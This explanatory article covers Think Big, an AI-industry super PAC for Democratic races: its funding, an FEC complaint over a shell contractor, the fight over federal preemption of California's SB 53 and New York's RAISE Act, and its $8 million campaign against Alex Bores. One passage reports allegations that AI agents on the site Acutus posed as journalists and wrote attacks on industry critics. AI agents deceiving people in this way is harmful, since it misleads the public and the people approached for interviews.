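# Think Big, the AI industry's super PAC for Democratic races

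## What is Think Big, and where does its money come from?

Think Big is an American political committee that spends money in Democratic races for Congress on behalf of donors from the artificial intelligence industry. It registered with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that oversees campaign finance, on 15 October 2025. In the year that followed it raised $25.03 million, almost all of it from a larger committee called Leading the Future. That committee draws mainly on gifts from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the firm's founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. The donors want one light set of national AI rules in place of state laws. (Think Big America, the nonprofit of Illinois governor JB Pritzker, is unrelated.)

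Think Big is a super PAC. It may accept contributions of any size from individuals, companies, unions and other committees, and may spend unlimited amounts on elections, but it may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Most of its advertising counts as independent expenditures, which are payments for messages that urge voters to elect or defeat a named candidate, made without coordination with any campaign or party. Super PACs report large independent expenditures to the FEC within a day or two. At longer intervals they report all their income and spending, with the names of donors and payees. Nonprofits organized under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code can also pay for political advertising, but they need not name their donors. Critics, including the watchdog group Campaign Legal Center in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), call this "dark money".

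### One set of donors, two parties

Leading the Future registered on 15 August 2025 and became public on 26 August, when Fortune (2025) reported that its backers were putting $100 million behind AI-friendly politicians of both parties. American Mission, the network's super PAC for Republican races, registered on 20 August. Think Big, its Democratic counterpart, followed two months later.

Leading the Future collects the large gifts and passes money on. Campaign Legal Center (2026) noted in a May 2026 complaint to the FEC that Leading the Future had reported no independent expenditures of its own. Think Big and American Mission buy the advertising about candidates, while Build American AI, a 501(c)(4), campaigns on AI as an issue. The network also has a state committee, American Mission Florida, and a later addition, Building the Future, a super PAC for candidates who favour data centres,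 which began advertising only in mid-October 2026. Its $2.51 million in independent expenditures all supported Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican, according to the *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) from Transformer, a publication that covers the politics of AI.

Two consultants run the network, one from Republican politics and one from Democratic politics. Zac Moffatt co-founded Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, and holds a senior post at its parent company, Stagwell. Josh Vlasto worked for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo and is Think Big's treasurer, the officer who signs its FEC reports. He was previously chief spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* traces Leading the Future's tactics and staff back to Fairshake's campaign.

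Fairshake spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes its method as gathering a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and spending generously on allies and possible allies in both parties. Much of the effect is meant to come from the fund's existence. A politician who has watched a colleague lose after heavy opposition advertising may decide that a vote against the industry on crypto or AI is not worth the trouble, and then the money need not be spent.

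The method requires allies in both parties, and separate committees make this easier when primary voters in each party dislike the other. Kolina Koltai of the investigative outlet Bellingcat compared the committees' advertisements in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (2026). Think Big told voters in Utah that the Democrat Ben McAdams "fought back against MAGA", while its Republican counterpart, American Mission, told voters in Texas that the Republican Chris Gober was a "MAGA warrior". Neither advertisement mentioned AI, and Leading the Future funded both. A political advertisement has to name the committee that paid for it, so a Democrat in Utah saw Think Big's name but nothing about the Republican committee. The two committees' websites have virtually the same mission statement, with the name of the party changed.

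The network's spending has favored Republicans, though. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page from a project that tracks political money, puts the network's independent expenditures at $37.6 million. Half of that supported Republicans and 28% supported Democrats. The remaining 22% opposed a Democrat, the New York assemblyman Alex Bores, and none of the money opposed a Republican.

### From donor to advertisement

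Four sources together give the order of the main gifts and transfers: Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which covers 2025; Citation Needed's dated list of gifts; a note by the advocacy group Tech Oversight (2026) on the transfers of early 2026; and the running totals in Transformer's *Think Big* (2026).

| Date | From | To | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 August 2025 | Andreessen Horowitz | Leading the Future | $25 million |
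| 12 September 2025 | Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| 21 October 2025 | Ron Conway | Think Big | $500,000 |
| 15 December 2025 | Leading the Future | Think Big | $5 million |
| 11 February 2026 | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| January to March 2026 | Leading the Future | Think Big | $5 million |
| April to 14 October 2026 | Leading the Future | Think Big | $14.5 million |

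Conway, the founder of the investment firm SV Angel, is the only large donor to give to Think Big directly. His $500,000 is 2% of its receipts. Think Big first paid for advertising, spending $118,350, on 10 December 2025, five days before Leading the Future sent it any money, so going by the reported dates, Conway's gift must have covered that payment. Since then Think Big has depended on Leading the Future, its parent, and has kept little in reserve. On 14 October 2026 it had $1.94 million in hand, while the network as a whole reported $34 million.

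OpenAI is not among the donors listed in Leading the Future's report for 2025. The Brockmans each gave $12.5 million in their own names. The only other contribution that year was $100,000 from the AI search company Perplexity.

The $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz appears twice in the committee's report, first as a gift from the firm and then as $12.5 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz, labeled "partnership attribution". When a partnership gives, the committee also has to record which partners the gift belongs to. The committee's total for 2025 was $50.1 million, which is the sum of the firm's $25 million, the Brockmans' $25 million and Perplexity's $100,000, so it includes no separate gifts from the founders. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, nonetheless reported that the two men had each personally given $12.5 million.

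The Campaign Legal Center seems to have counted both sets of entries for the same gifts. Its complaint lists $25 million from Andreessen, $25 million from Horowitz and another $50 million from their firm, for a network total of "over $125 million". Koltai also gives $125 million, citing FEC filings. With each gift counted once, Leading the Future had raised $75.1 million, which is the figure Citation Needed uses. About $50 million came from the Andreessen Horowitz side and $25 million from the Brockmans.

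The network's announced figures have always exceeded those in its filings. It announced $100 million at its launch in August 2025. By the first full report, in January 2026, it was announcing $125 million, while Leading the Future's receipts, including some bank interest, were $50.3 million. (This $125 million matches the double-counted total, apparently by coincidence.) Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the network said Leading the Future and its affiliated groups had raised more than $140 million. The filings at that point showed a little over half that amount.

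The announced total may exceed reported receipts because it includes pledges, which a committee reports to the FEC only when the money arrives, or gifts to Build American AI, whose donors and receipts are not public. Outsiders can't tell how much of the gap each accounts for. When the February money from Andreessen and Horowitz appeared, Tech Oversight could not tell whether it was a new gift or payment of an earlier pledge. The dated gifts up to February 2026 add up to the full $75.1 million. No large donation to Leading the Future appears after that, and its reported receipts never reached the $100 million announced at its launch.

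Think Big had paid out $23.09 million by 14 October 2026, but its independent expenditures totaled only $18.79 million even by 1 December. At least $4.3 million had therefore gone to something else or had not yet been used for advertising about a named candidate.

Ordinary overhead would be enough to explain the $4.3 million gap, which is about 19% of the $23.09 million. By late April 2026, Think Big had spent $6.72 million, about a quarter of it ($1.73 million) on operating costs. An appendix to the complaint itemises most of those costs: about $600,000 for polling, another $600,000 for texting services, and smaller sums for research and consultants.

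Timing is probably a factor too. In an expenditure report of 21 August 2026, Think Big (2026) disclosed $315,803 of direct mail and television advertising for Dan Koh, a Democrat running in Massachusetts, and dated the payments 27 February. A contractor had apparently held the money for almost six months before Think Big assigned it to a candidate. Any such advance counts as spending immediately but as an independent expenditure only later.

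### Lantern Production Consultants

The contractor in that report is Lantern Production Consultants LLC, and Think Big buys almost everything through it. On 5 May 2026, the Campaign Legal Center filed an FEC complaint about this arrangement against Think Big and American Mission, naming Vlasto in his role as treasurer. By then, Think Big had paid Lantern $6,499,447, or 96.8% of the $6,715,802 it had spent, including all of its independent expenditures. American Mission had paid a similar share to Summit Ridge Media Group.

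Federal law requires a political committee to report the name and address of everyone it pays more than $200 in a year, with the date, amount and purpose of each payment. The rule is harder to apply to subcontractors. In 1983 the FEC advised Walter Mondale's presidential campaign that it could list its media consultant without listing everyone the consultant paid. The FEC reasoned that the consultant was separate from the campaign and shared no staff with it, that they had negotiated their contract at arm's length, and that the consultant expected to have other clients.

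The complaint argues that Lantern fails this test. Lantern was formed in Delaware on 30 October 2025, fifteen days after Think Big registered and on the same day as Summit Ridge. Its address is a rented mailbox in Sparks, Nevada. It has no website, and no other federal committee has reported paying it. Yet Think Big reported that it bought research, polling, television and digital advertising, direct mail, text messages and several kinds of consulting from Lantern. Even an established firm seldom provides all of these services, and Lantern was only a few weeks old. The centre concludes that Lantern is a shell that takes Think Big's money and passes it to the real suppliers, whose names then never appear in the reports.

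Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* gives two possible reasons why the network would hide its suppliers. Suppliers may not want to be known for working against AI regulation. They may also fear losing other business, since politicians press consultants to serve only one party and this network serves two. If the centre is right, voters also lose a way to spot possible illegal coordination. A candidate and a super PAC could coordinate through a supplier that works for both at the same time, and outsiders can identify the shared supplier only if both disclose whom they pay.

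The evidence is suggestive but circumstantial. The complaint relies on three older cases in which the FEC insisted on the names behind a contractor, and in each of them a known person linked the campaign to the company. An official of Steve Stockman's congressional campaign was a principal of the firm it paid. Woody Jenkins, a Senate candidate in 1996, admitted routing payments through his media consultant to hide his dealings with a company connected to the white supremacist David Duke. In Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign, the contractor's only principal held a post in the campaign. Nobody has publicly identified an owner, officer or employee of Lantern, and the complaint concedes that the public record does not show whether it has any staff. The centre infers the link to the network from dates, addresses and the lack of other clients. That may well be enough for the FEC to open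 an investigation, which requires only "reason to believe" that a violation occurred, and an investigation could establish who owns Lantern.

Leading the Future told *Wired* that its tactics were legal, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Intercept. The group did not reply when The Intercept asked for comment. The arrangement continued after the complaint, and by late October 2026 Think Big's payments to Lantern had reached $21.3 million, still more than 90% of its spending.

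The network has some precedent on its side. Donald Trump's campaigns have used similar companies, and his lawyers argued that committees rarely have to itemise a contractor's "ultimate payees", according to AP's *A new mystery firm enters Trump's orbit*. The FEC dismissed an earlier, similar complaint against Trump's 2020 campaign committee. Three Republican commissioners explained in June 2022 that a committee must itemise a contractor's payees only where the contractor is "merely a conduit" for someone else's payment. The FEC needs four votes to pursue a case, so three were enough to stop it. The Campaign Legal Center sued over the dismissal, and that suit was still open when the center filed its complaint against Think Big.

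The FEC could not have acted on the new complaint anyway. The law requires four members for any enforcement decision, and the commission lost its quorum in the spring of 2025 and later fell to two members, both Democrats. By December 2026 it had a backlog of more than 300 cases. Greenwood (2026) reported in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* on 7 December that the Senate was expected to confirm two Republican members, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, that evening. Their arrival would restore the quorum, but with only four members, each enforcement decision would have to be unanimous. The five-year limit for seeking civil penalties is less of a worry here than in many of the older cases, because Think Big's first payment to Lantern dates from December 2025.

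## What AI rules does the network want, and which state laws does it oppose?

The network wants Congress to pass one national AI law that would override state laws, which is called preemption. A valid federal law prevails over state laws that conflict with it, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject at all. In its launch release, published by Georgia CEO as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), the network promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation, enable China to gain global AI superiority" or hold back AI's benefits. It planned to begin in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. The first three have since passed safety laws for developers of the most advanced models.

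At the launch, Moffatt and Vlasto warned of "a patchwork of regulation", according to SiliconANGLE (2025). They said they would judge candidates by their commitment to a national framework that creates jobs and "protects the safety of users, families, and communities", Axios reported in April 2026. In an interview for CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), Vlasto called for a "broad, national, consistent framework" and denied that the network opposed state laws in principle. CNBC also found that the network accepts some safeguards, including protections for children online.

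None of these statements specifies what developers would have to do, which agency would enforce the rules, or whether states could keep stricter ones. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that Build American AI and its affiliates had never given concrete details of the national standard they were advertising. Apart from the privacy policy, the only mention of regulation it found on Build American AI's website was a template letter asking legislators to "clear away unnecessary regulations". The network's changing treatment of New York's RAISE Act is probably the best guide to what it would accept.

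### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both cover frontier models, which the New York law defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most duties fall on large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Both laws require these companies to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. In New York, a catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

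| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amendment signed 27 March 2026 |
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |

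The New York law was originally tougher. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says that the amendment lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million, and replaced a definition of large developers based on computing power with California's revenue threshold. The changes followed pressure from the technology industry, as Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, but the law kept its shorter reporting deadline.

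Think Big's first advertisement against Alex Bores, the act's author in the state assembly, claimed that the act "hands AI to state regulators and creates a chaotic patchwork of state rules" (The Hill, 2026). By July, however, Vlasto was citing the network's support for the final RAISE Act as proof that it did not oppose state laws. According to CNBC, the network had objected to the more aggressive earlier version. That fits the cut in penalties, but it does not fit the advertisement very well, because the final act still leaves oversight to state regulators and its reporting deadline still differs from California's.

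The best-documented reactions to SB 53 came from companies, and they differed. Collin McCune, head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, told Reuters that the bill's biggest danger was the precedent of states taking the lead, which would create "a patchwork of 50 compliance regimes", according to Industry Insider — California. After the governor signed it, McCune said it had some thoughtful provisions but warned that it "risks squeezing out startups", Fortune (2025) reported. His firm has also argued that state AI laws could violate the Constitution by burdening interstate commerce, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. McCune wants states to police harmful uses of AI but not regulate its development.

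OpenAI also lobbied against SB 53, warning California's governor in a letter that the bill would duplicate other rules. After the bill became law, OpenAI said it was "pleased" that California had created a path toward "harmonization with the federal government". Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* contrasts this comment with McCune's.

Andreessen Horowitz, the network's largest donor, funds Leading the Future as a firm, so its views are a fair guide to what that donor wants. OpenAI's connection is looser. In June 2026, OpenAI stated in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that Greg and Anna Brockman support the network in a personal capacity and that no outside political group represents the company's views. The publication Obsolete collects evidence that people in Washington nonetheless see the network as representing OpenAI. Dave Kasten, an AI policy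 strategist, said that congressional offices routinely attribute the network's demands to OpenAI. *Wired* reported that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, helped set up the network, although Lehane said he was no longer involved in running it. This shows influence at the start, but not whether OpenAI has any say over the network now.

### What preemption would remove

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue offers a frontier model in New York in 2027. Under the text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, it must:

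- publish a safety framework and follow it;
- publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessments;
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, and tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
- send the state a summary of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months;
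- file a statement naming its main owners, and pay a share of the regulator's costs.

If Congress overrode the RAISE Act and put nothing in its place, all these duties would lapse. The company could still publish a framework voluntarily, as the big developers did before the law, but New York could no longer penalize it for ignoring its own plan. General laws, such as those on fraud and defective products, would still apply if the federal law exempted them, as the main proposals of 2026 do. But those laws are mostly used after someone has been harmed, while the RAISE Act's reports are meant to reach officials earlier.

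New York's law also includes a milder way to deal with duplicate rules. The state regulator may accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's rule if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter and the state receives copies of the reports.

### The federal effort since 2025

In 2025, the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and no federal rules to replace them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium, and Leading the Future launched the following month.

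The next attempt came that autumn, when President Trump called for a single federal standard and Republicans tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill. Build American AI put $10 million into a campaign for a national policy, according to CNBC's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025). Republican leaders dropped the provision anyway, as *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports.

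Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) covers the order alongside New York's law. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so Trump also told White House officials to draft recommendations for Congress.

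Under proposals the White House published in March 2026, states would keep their general laws on child protection, fraud and consumer rights, and their control over where data centers go. They could not regulate AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly regulate development, so they conflict with that restriction.

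In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the draft would turn SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 into national standards, which state attorneys general could help enforce. The company in the example would again have to follow a published safety plan and report incidents, now to both federal and state regulators. It would also face outside audits, which New York does not require. The FAQ lists no equivalent of New York's quarterly summaries or ownership filings, so those might disappear.

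A narrower bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, took its provisions on audits and transparency reports from the larger draft, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* on 23 July. Steve Scalise, the House Republican leader, told CNBC in July that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do". By late September Congress had passed no such law, and News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) said it was unlikely to pass one before the elections.

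Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in November. *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, describes Trahan's plans to require independent testing of leading models and to clarify when companies are liable for harm. Trump can veto such bills, and an override takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Democrats could instead attach AI rules to bills that Congress must pass every year.

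In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to push any law toward light regulation. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to outlast the election but see a chance of a federal standard. A deal would probably have to give Republicans some preemption and Democrats some binding safeguards. As of early December 2026, no federal law preempts SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect within weeks.

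### The case for one standard, and the case against

The industry usually argues that differing state laws make compliance expensive. A company that operates nationwide must satisfy every state, and California and New York already set different deadlines for similar reports. But CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding bills failed and that the modest ones that passed require roughly what companies already do. Companies therefore face three similar laws, not 50 conflicting ones. Supporters of preemption can reply that the next state may pass a stricter law, and that replacing nearly identical state laws with a single federal one would lose little. The second point holds only if the federal law keeps their content.

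The argument about small firms is stronger against some state laws than others. A startup below the $500 million threshold is exempt from most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and one that trains only smaller models is exempt from both. McCune's complaint fits another California law, AB 2013, much better, because that law requires developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data. Trahan's office cites the burden on startups and open-source developers as a reason to override it.

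When the network launched, McCune said in CryptoSlate's *AI coalition launches $100M SuperPAC to shape US tech policy* that AI was "a race with China" that the US could lose through bad policy. The argument is weak against the two existing laws. Neither makes a developer wait for a state to approve a model, so any delay would come from paperwork and extra caution. The argument would be stronger against a state law that restricted training or release.

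New York Governor Kathy Hochul defended state AI laws when she signed the RAISE Act, saying the states were setting a benchmark while "the federal government lags behind". In a letter published by Tech Oversight in April 2026, a coalition urged Democrats in Congress to reject the network's endorsements. It argued that preemption would ban state laws that protect children from dangerous AI products, curb surveillance pricing and protect workers.

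The best reply to the letter is that preemption can be narrower. The Obernolte-Trahan draft would preserve state laws on how people use AI once it is deployed, along with product liability, civil rights and workplace protections. This answers much of the letter, but states could still not go further than Congress on the safety of frontier models. The Institute for Law & AI opposes the draft as written but would welcome a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who co-chairs his party's House commission on AI, told CNBC that there was bipartisan disapproval of "preempting with nothing". Many people in this debate, then, care more about what a federal law contains than about the principle of having one.

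### Public First

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First in 2025 to counter Leading the Future. Like Leading the Future, it has a nonprofit, Public First Action, and separate super PACs for Democratic and Republican races. Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, announced a $20 million gift to the nonprofit in February 2026, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines", according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). A spokesman later told CNBC that the group could use the gift only to educate the public about AI policy.

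Public First Action does not disclose its donors, but Anthropic announced its own gift. The group said it had raised $80 million by the end of June, which would make that gift a quarter of the total. Carson said that employees of OpenAI and Google had also given. In July the group started a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among conservatives, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*.

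The two networks are closer on policy than their advertising suggests. Both accept some safeguards, and both could accept a federal law that overrides state laws. Carson told CNBC that preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Washington produced a comprehensive federal approach. Public First wants to keep the state laws until then. Leading the Future's affiliates have backed efforts to overturn them before any replacement exists, according to Transformer. Commercial rivalry may intensify the dispute. Molly White, an independent researcher, told NPR that the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic".

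### Build American AI's campaigns

Think Big's advertisements often avoid AI, but Build American AI argues for the policy itself. At its launch in October 2025, it planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising by the spring, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). It later promoted a list of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer found that the group had spent $500,000 to $600,000 on advertisements to collect the sign-ups, or about a dollar a name. Some of the advertisements asked people to help "beat China", and one said that "Congress must act now". The names may well be real, but clicking on an advertisement is weak evidence of support for preemption.

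The group also paid for messages that did not carry its name. Taylor Lorenz reported in *Wired* in May 2026 that marketing agencies had offered influencers, including her, deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's progress in AI as a threat. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) objected that the resulting advertisements did not disclose who paid for them, and that the campaign sought left-of-center influencers with audiences interested in lifestyle and family.

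In June, Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an industry watchdog, linked Build American AI to two sock puppet accounts on X, which posed as independent people. One, "Doomers are dumb", mocked critics of AI. The other, "John Doomer", posed as one and posted violent material, including a picture of an assault rifle. People associated with the network had blamed similar rhetoric for attacks on the property of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In its reply, Build American AI said the accounts were not a core part of its strategy but did not deny a connection to them.

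The evidence about Acutus, an automated news site, is less settled. In April 2026 the Midas Project alleged that a contractor for Build American AI was using the site, where AI agents posed as journalists, requested interviews and produced articles attacking the industry's critics. Leading the Future said it had not known of the site until the allegation was published. It said a vendor seemed to have used Acutus, and that it had ended the vendor's contract. Nobody has publicly shown that the network's leaders ordered or approved the work.

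## Why did Think Big spend $8 million against Alex Bores, and did it decide the race?

Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, was the only candidate in either party whom the network spent money to defeat. Think Big spent $8.16 million on advertising against him, and on 23 June 2026 he lost the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress by four percentage points. It is unclear whether the advertising caused his loss, because the attacks also brought him publicity and up to $19 million in outside support, and the winner, Micah Lasher, had the support of party leaders and a billionaire.

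### An open seat in Manhattan

Representative Jerry Nadler announced in September 2025 that he would retire after more than 30 years in Congress. His district, New York's 12th, runs from about 14th Street to the top of Central Park. Democrats have a seven-to-one advantage there, according to West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* (2026). The primary winner would therefore almost certainly win the seat and could expect to keep it for years.

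Four candidates drew most of the attention. Bores and Lasher were state assemblymen from the Upper East Side and the Upper West Side, respectively. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy, had a large social media following, and George Conway, a lawyer and former Republican, campaigned on impeaching President Trump.

Bores entered the race in October 2025. He had worked at Palantir, a data company that has a contract with ICE, the federal immigration agency, and says he left because of its immigration work. On 17 November the heads of Leading the Future named him as their first target. They accused him of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country's edge in AI, according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025). Bores (2026) wrote in *The Nation* that the group first pledged to spend "millions" against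 him, then raised this to at least $10 million three weeks later.

The network disliked Bores because of the RAISE Act, but beating him could do little for its policy aims. Lasher had co-sponsored the same act. Newsday (2026) reported that Morten Bay, a researcher at the University of Southern California, called such a liberal district an odd place for the network to invest. Molly White, the independent researcher, told NPR that one junior member of Congress would have little influence on AI law. She thought the super PACs on both sides mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

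Adam Billen of Encode AI, an advocacy group that favors regulation, said in *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026) that the network's goal was "to scare other legislators into submission". Billen opposes the network, so his account of its motives is not neutral. But Bores says the network's founders talked publicly of wanting to "make an example" of him, and targeting him makes more sense as a warning than as an attempt to change a vote in Congress.

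### What the advertisements said

Think Big's first advertisement, in December 2025, attacked Bores for wanting states to regulate AI (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, CNN). It warned that laws like his would "crush innovation".

The second advertisement, in January 2026, was about Palantir and ICE. Wright's *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations* quotes the narrator: "ICE is powered by Bores' tech. Manhattan is smarter than that." Think Big also claimed that Bores had made hundreds of thousands of dollars building and selling technology for ICE. His campaign sent letters to Think Big and the television stations demanding that they stop running the advertisement, according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026).

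Bores did work at Palantir while it held an ICE contract. He says he never worked on that contract and that he declined to include immigration work in a Justice Department contract he did work on. Vlasto responded with a statement that accused Bores of hypocrisy and called on him to disclose all his work at Palantir, but gave no evidence that he had worked on the ICE contract. The network was accused of hypocrisy too, because Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale is one of its donors. Vlasto said Lonsdale had given to American Mission, the Republican super PAC, not Think Big.

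By June, Think Big had turned to attacking Bores over his own backers. During a commercial break in a televised debate, it ran an advertisement claiming that corporate interests had "bought and sold" him, Fortune (2026) reported. Two advertisements supporting Bores followed immediately. In one, a robotic voice introduced itself as the AI super PAC "designed to destroy Alex Bores".

Think Big opened with AI regulation and then campaigned mostly on other things. Public opinion is the most likely reason. Gallup found in 2025 that 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep safety rules for AI even if that slowed development, so telling Manhattan Democrats that Bores regulated AI could easily have won him votes. Billen thinks the order was deliberate, with the first advertisement meant to show politicians what had angered the network and the second to show them how much damage the network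 could do.

### How the spending grew

Think Big's filings on the FEC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) give a running total for each race. Two of them, with the Campaign Legal Center's count in its May complaint and Transformer's final figure, give this picture:

| Date | Think Big's spending against Bores |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | about $118,000 |
| 14 February 2026 | $1.22 million |
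| Early May 2026 | more than $2.4 million |
| 10 June 2026 (FEC filing) | $6.47 million |
| Final total | $8.16 million |

The February and June figures are totals for the calendar year, so they probably leave out the December payment. Think Big spent about 70% of the money in roughly the last seven weeks before the vote. The final total fell short of the $10 million the network had pledged but was still 43% of Think Big's independent expenditures in all races.

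### The money for Bores and for Lasher

Public First, which Anthropic backs, entered the race in February. Its Democratic super PAC began with $450,000, and by then Think Big had spent $1.1 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, set up a super PAC called You Can Push Back and pledged about $3.5 million. He said his decision "resulted directly from OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates" who want regulation. Progressive groups funded a smaller committee, the Guardrails Alliance PAC, which spent $250,000 on two videos, Wimbish reported in *The American Prospect*.

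Published totals for this side differ mainly because they count different groups:

- NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* gives roughly $13 million, for Public First's network alone.
- City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* gives around $18 million, using Politico's tally of Anthropic-linked super PACs and Larsen's.
- Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, gives $19 million, for super PACs that favor AI safety, including Public First.

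The reported figures are mostly consistent. Sledge found that the two AI networks spent a combined $21.3 million for or against Bores. Subtracting Think Big's $8.16 million leaves $13.1 million for Public First, which matches NOTUS's figure. Adding Larsen's pledge brings that to $16.6 million. Another super PAC, funded partly by an Anthropic researcher, spent $1.8 million, and including that and the Guardrails Alliance's videos brings the total to about $18.7 million. West Side Spirit gives a lower figure for Public First Action, about $11 million, which may leave out some late spending.

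In the fight over AI, Bores's supporters outspent Think Big by more than two to one. But Stand For New York, a super PAC funded solely by former mayor Michael Bloomberg, spent $10 million promoting Lasher. Together, the two super PACs spent about $18 million in ways that helped Lasher, nearly as much as super PACs spent for Bores. AdImpact, an advertising database, ranks the contest as the second most expensive House primary on record, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026).

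### The result

Lasher won with 41,940 votes (38.9%) to Bores's 37,637 (34.9%), a margin of 4,303. Schlossberg received 10.9%, the public health expert Nina Schwalbe 7.2% and Conway 6.1%. In total, 107,890 people voted, and super PACs had spent about $340 per vote cast.

Lasher won the Upper West Side comfortably, as most people expected, but he also carried many precincts on the Upper East Side, where Bores had his base. Bores did best in younger neighborhoods. A Siena survey for AARP (2026) had pointed to this age split three weeks earlier, with Lasher ahead by 32% to 21% among likely voters aged 50 and over.

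In his concession speech, Bores said that "a handful of oligarchs" opposed to any regulation had tried to make an example of the race. "This was a huge and unprecedented fight, and we did not back down," he said, according to Fortune (2026).

### Did the advertising beat him?

The advertising decided the race if it moved at least 2,152 people, about 2% of those who voted, from Bores to Lasher. NOTUS called the outcome one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election. Some evidence suggests that the attacks reached voters. In Hart Research Associates' *NY 12 CD Primary Survey* (2026), conducted in March, 20% of likely voters said they had recently heard mostly negative things about Bores, while 14% had heard mostly positive ones. Seventeen percent viewed him negatively, compared with 6% for Lasher.

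But Lasher had advantages unrelated to Think Big. Nadler and Governor Kathy Hochul, both of whom he had worked for, endorsed him, as did Bloomberg. Rogelberg writes that people expected Lasher to win. Bores also had prominent endorsements, from former representative Carolyn Maloney, the city's teachers' union and the state AFL-CIO, and some observers thought he was the favorite.

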